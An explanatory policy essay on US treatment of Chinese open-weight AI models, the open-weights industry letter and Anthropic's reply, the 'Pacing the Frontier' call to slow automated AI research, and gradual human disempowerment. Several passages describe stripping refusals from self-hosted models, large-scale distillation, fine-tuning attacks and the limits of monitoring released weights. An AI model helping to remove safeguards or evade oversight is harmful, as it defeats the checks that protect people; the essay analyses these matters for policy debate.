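The government has not banned Chinese models. Its framework for reviewing new models, completed in August, excludes open models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, concluded that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

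In September three US security agencies published a warning about distillation. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that they accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024. By mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List over this, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

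A listing might have achieved little anyway. Z.ai is already on the list, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes, but American companies can still download its models.

In November the administration was considering a milder measure. ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes a plan to make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The plan would affect Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Airbnb responded that it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them through US-based hosts. Companies do not seem to have been deterred so far, since the three most used models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese.

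Members of Congress have focused on what the government buys. Zhou describes a House bill that would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A clause in the Senate's annual defence bill would stop the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, and any model substantially derived from them. The clause would probably cover Singapore's Qwen-based SEA-LION models. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October. A software company with both federal and private customers might still drop Chinese models altogether to avoid maintaining two versions of its product.

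On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report comparing Chinese models with equipment from Huawei, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. The committees think models will be harder to find than the equipment, since anyone can adapt them, rename them and build them into another product. They estimate that replacing a model can take months, so even customers who chose a free, open-weight model to avoid dependence may find it hard to switch.

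### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

Nvidia's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists 25 signatories, and Microsoft's listed more than 270 companies and organisations by 3 August. The signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The possible ban on Chinese models prompted the letter, but the text does not mention China.

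Much of the letter is about business. The signatories argue that open weights increase competition, lower costs and let customers control their own data instead of depending on one provider. Dario Amodei, who wrote *Our position on open-weights models* for Anthropic, agrees with most of this and calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good".

The letter's claims about safety are more controversial. The signatories argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 six weeks earlier was a good example, since one government order cut off every customer. Amodei does not respond to this argument, even though the models were Anthropic's.

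Amodei disputes the claim that openness helps people build safeguards. The signatories argue that many researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop protections. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, because it is very difficult to add guardrails to a published model or monitor its use, and nobody can withdraw it. The experiments with safeguards support both views, because researchers needed the weights to run many of the tests, but the same access lets users remove a model's refusals.

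The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, as Hugging Face did in July. Amodei offers biology as a counterexample, worrying that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. The letter's argument works better for software, which developers can often fix within weeks, though defenders still need time to prepare before attackers get the same model.

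Amodei slightly overstates the position he rejects. He denies that open models "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, but the signatories write only that AI safety "may depend on" letting more people test models. The more important disagreement is about timing. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released. Since nobody can recall published weights, waiting for demonstrated harm could mean acting too late. Amodei has the better argument, at least for the most capable models. The tests would have to be harder for open models, however, because attackers can fine-tune the weights.

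Amodei opposes a ban because the users he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, and keeping those businesses from using Kimi would not stop criminals. He would rather keep advanced chips out of China and crack down on large-scale distillation. He also wants China to take part in the testing, and thinks it might agree to some cooperation on biological weapons because they would endanger China too.

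### What each company stood to gain

Almost everyone in this debate had money at stake. The table groups some of the better-known signatories by their most obvious interest.

| Company | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Intel | Signed | Sell chips to people who run models themselves |
| Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave | Signed | Rent out computing power for running models |
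| Hugging Face, Fireworks AI, Together AI | Signed | Distribute or host open-weight models |
| Replit, DoorDash, Coinbase | Signed | Want cheaper models for their own products |
| CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks | Signed | Sell cyber defence and can build it on open models |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Signed | Invest in start-ups that need cheap AI |
| Meta, Mistral, Reflection AI | Signed | Publish open-weight models, but compete with Chinese ones |
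| Google, OpenAI | Signed late | Sell closed models and publish some open ones |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Sells closed models that compete with cheaper open ones |

Michele Catasta, Replit's president, openly wants Chinese models to put pressure on prices in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026). Nvidia has another reason to support open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic are developing their own chips, so Nvidia may come to depend more on customers who run open models. It has also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, according to Zhou.

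Google's and OpenAI's decisions to sign are harder to explain, since a ban would have removed some of their cheapest rivals. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that both signed over the weekend after not signing at first. Forlini suspects that OpenAI, having just had to work closely with officials on the release of GPT-5.6, did not want the government deciding which models companies may sell. If so, OpenAI was protecting its own freedom to release closed models.

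Amodei admits that a ban would shield American companies from competition, but says this "has never been my goal". His opposition to a ban goes against Anthropic's immediate interest, which makes it more credible. But the measures he prefers would also help Anthropic. Chinese developers with fewer chips and less access to Claude's outputs would probably fall further behind, and Anthropic could then charge more.

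### What Pacing the Frontier asks for

*Pacing the Frontier* is about the speed of AI development and never mentions open weights. Its signatories believe that AI companies may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want the option to slow down later but do not call for a slowdown now.

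Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that 1,324 employees of AI companies had signed the letter by 2 August, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives an early count of 546 signatories from Anthropic (nearly 10% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google (about 2%). Many of the signatories probably own shares in their employers. A slowdown would cost those companies sales, but it could preserve their lead if it stopped newcomers from catching up.

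The employees turned to the government because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each does better individually by refusing. If Anthropic pauses and OpenAI does not, Anthropic loses customers and the world gets little extra safety. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extreme risks from AI, welcomed the statement but complained that it played down the chance that AI could kill everyone.

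Some people soon wanted more than preparation. In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development. That month Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

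OpenAI signed the industry letter and endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. The two are compatible as long as the letter applies to models that are safe to publish and *Pacing the Frontier* applies to training much more powerful ones. They conflict when an open-weight developer reaches the frontier. The industry letter's request for more computing power for start-ups could also make a slowdown harder to supervise, because more organisations would be able to train large models.

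### Leaving a provider without leaving AI

Neither the industry letter nor Anthropic's reply addresses what happens to people's influence when they can choose among many AI providers but AI does most of the work. A company that switches from Claude to GLM-5.2 has not gone back to employing people for the work Claude was doing.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the economy. Consumers account for about 70% of US spending, and workers have received about 60% of US income for more than a century. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AI can do nearly all that work more cheaply, workers lose their income, and businesses have less reason to produce what workers want.

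This can happen without anyone planning it. A company that requires human approval for every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide in seconds. Copying an AI system is also much faster than training a person. Young people who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to learn it, which leaves fewer people able to do the work if the AI is withdrawn. Wages are a poor early warning because, in a simple model in the paper, they rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

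The paper makes a similar argument about states. Governments have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so even dictators have had a reason not to hurt too many of them. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated police and tax revenue from AI companies would depend much less on its citizens, as some oil-rich states already do.

Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a movement that destroyed its own followers would eventually disappear. AI systems could keep such a movement's ideas going without human followers. They could also produce most of the news, stories and companionship that people receive, giving people less say in how their culture develops.

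Solving one of these problems can make another worse. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think people could become rich and still lose control over what the economy produces. In a worse case, people could struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI systems use these resources more profitably. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

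The argument's least certain claim is that people would fail to act in time. Voters could use their power to tax AI, require human officials or give the public a stake in AI companies before that power weakens. Kulveit and colleagues want such measures but warn that a country that gives up some of AI's benefits to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind countries that do not.

### Whether individual exit slows the replacement of people

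Easy exit probably speeds up the replacement of workers by AI. Tom's Hardware's office tasks cost it an average of $31 each with Fable 5 and $2.40 with GLM-5.2. Suppose an employee costs $20 per task. The employee is cheaper than Fable 5, but switching to GLM-5.2 would save the employer $17.60 per task. GLM-5.2 did the tasks less well than Fable 5, so some employers might still prefer the employee to GLM-5.2. But if competition from open-weight models made Anthropic cut its price to $10 per task, the employee could lose the job to Fable 5, even at a company that had never considered an open-weight model.

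Cheap AI also helps some workers. A self-employed translator can use it to take on more clients, and a small firm can offer services that only large firms could afford to offer before. The translator's gain lasts only as long as clients still need a translator. AI prices would probably fall even without open weights, so open weights may hasten the replacement of workers rather than cause it.

Running open-weight models itself protects a government from foreign providers but does not make it more answerable to its own citizens. A ministry that runs Qwen on its own servers can also remove the model's refusals. If a government wanted help identifying protesters, Anthropic could refuse, but nobody outside the government could stop it from using a self-hosted model. Losing that outside check matters most where officials and police would have refused to do the work themselves.

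The effects on culture are more mixed. SEA-LION gives Southeast Asians more say in what AI writes for them, but AI may then write more of what they read. Open weights would also have let the people most attached to GPT-4o keep it as a companion indefinitely.

The claim that nobody can switch an open-weight model off is exaggerated. A parliament could require that people, rather than AI models, decide benefit claims, and most ministries would obey whether their model was open or closed. But the parliament could not order one company to stop an open-weight model everywhere. Open weights protect a hospital against an unreasonable order from the US government, but they also make a reasonable collective decision harder to enforce.

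Over time, lost skills may matter more than who holds the weights. A tax office that dismisses its clerks and relies on AI for ten years will struggle to do without it, even if the office rents a closed model that the provider could turn off tomorrow.

### The best case for dispersed control

The best argument for open weights as a protection against disempowerment is that people will need their own AI to keep up with institutions that use it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates, which would faithfully represent a person's interests in negotiations or politics too fast and complex for people to follow alone. A delegate is useful only if it does not secretly serve the other side. For example, a trade union negotiating with Anthropic over pay would be unwise to rely on Claude for its strategy. If the union ran an open-weight model on its own server, it could keep its plans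 private and be sure that Anthropic had not changed the model.

Citizens could check on governments in the same way. If officials use AI to write thousands of pages of rules, a local newspaper may need AI to find out who benefits. It could not safely depend on AI for this if the government could tell its only provider to refuse. Open weights also make it harder for two or three companies to dominate politics through their control of AI while people can still vote for rules that protect them.

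This would help prevent a small group of people from gaining too much power. Kulveit and colleagues are at least as worried that power will pass from people in general to AI systems. If a union's members no longer understand what their AI delegate is negotiating, the union still has an advocate but has lost some of its own influence. It is also exposed to any bias or hidden flaw that the model's original developer left in the weights.

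Downloaded weights also earn their owner very little, because anyone else can download them. If a million people offer to do bookkeeping with the same free model, competition will push the price down to roughly the cost of running it. Customers benefit, but most of the remaining income goes to whoever owns the chips and power stations. Amodei argued similarly in August that open weights shift power to the owners of computing capacity. To keep their economic influence, people who have lost their wages would need a share of that capacity or a government still accountable to them.

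Dispersed control therefore seems most useful when people also act together. A union, a city or a group of small states can afford hardware and experts that an individual cannot, and can bargain over how an employer or government uses AI. Individuals who switch to a cheaper model on their own get a better deal from their providers, but they have no say in how many jobs their employers automate.

### What released weights do to a slowdown

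Any slowdown would leave in place the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Suppose that, on an invented capability scale, the best closed model scores 100 and the best open-weight model 90 when governments agree to stop training stronger ones. They then discover that anything above 85 is too dangerous for general use. Anthropic and OpenAI can withdraw or restrict their models, but copies of the open-weight model will stay in use, so governments cannot bring the capability available to the public below 90.

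People can also raise the floor during the slowdown by fine-tuning the released model, giving it better tools or running more copies of it. If it is good at AI research, they could use it to look for cheaper ways to train its successor. Governments could control some of this activity much more easily than the rest.

| Activity during a slowdown | Can governments stop it? |
|---|---|
| Training a new frontier model | Mostly, because it takes thousands of advanced chips |
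| Publishing the weights of a finished model | Yes, if the developer's government acts first |
| Running millions of copies of a published model | Partly, through large data centres |
| Running one copy, or removing its refusals | No, except by catching individual users |

New training is easier to control because it takes so much computing power. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, and assuming an Nvidia H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, training Kimi K2.5 would have taken about 5,500 of these chips for a month. GPT-5 would have taken over 60,000. A hospital with eight of them would need more than 50 years to repeat K2.5's training. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues needed only two chips for their fine-tuning attack on a small filtered model.

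Governments already regulate large amounts of computing power. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that a US rule of 16 November makes overseas data centres identify their end users if they serve companies in China, Russia and certain other countries. The rule also requires more licences for selling chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries where the risk of diversion is high. The US wants to keep China behind, but an international agreement to slow AI development everywhere could use similar checks. The rule came after investigators suspected a Singapore-based company, Megaspeed, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, so these controls do not stop all diversion.

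A fixed limit on computing power would also become less effective. A limit just below GPT-5's level would have allowed K2.5, which scored almost as well. Governments would have to lower the limit as training methods improved, and each reduction would subject smaller developers to it.

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives governments a short time to decide. For Mythos Preview's cyber abilities, they had from April until Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in late August. Only an agreement reached before then could have kept those abilities out of general circulation. Negotiations between the US and China would probably take longer than those five months, which is a good reason to develop the tools that *Pacing the Frontier* asks for before anyone needs them.

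Such an agreement would have to cover open-weight developers as well as the leading closed companies. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google paused while Moonshot and Z.ai continued, the Chinese companies might catch up within months and publish the result. Or they might slow down once there were no new American models to distil. Zhou reports that Anthropic's measures against distillation cut by 90 to 99% the amount of Claude's reasoning that outsiders could extract. But developers with enough chips can make progress without copying, so American companies would be taking a risk by relying on their own pause to stop everyone else.

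Dean Ball, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an OpenAI employee, thinks an agreement between the US and China would be enough to begin with. Open weights could make other countries more willing to accept it. Singapore, for example, would have less to fear from a halt in frontier training if it could keep using and adapting models it had already downloaded, and much more reason to object if the halt left a few American companies in control of the only capable models.
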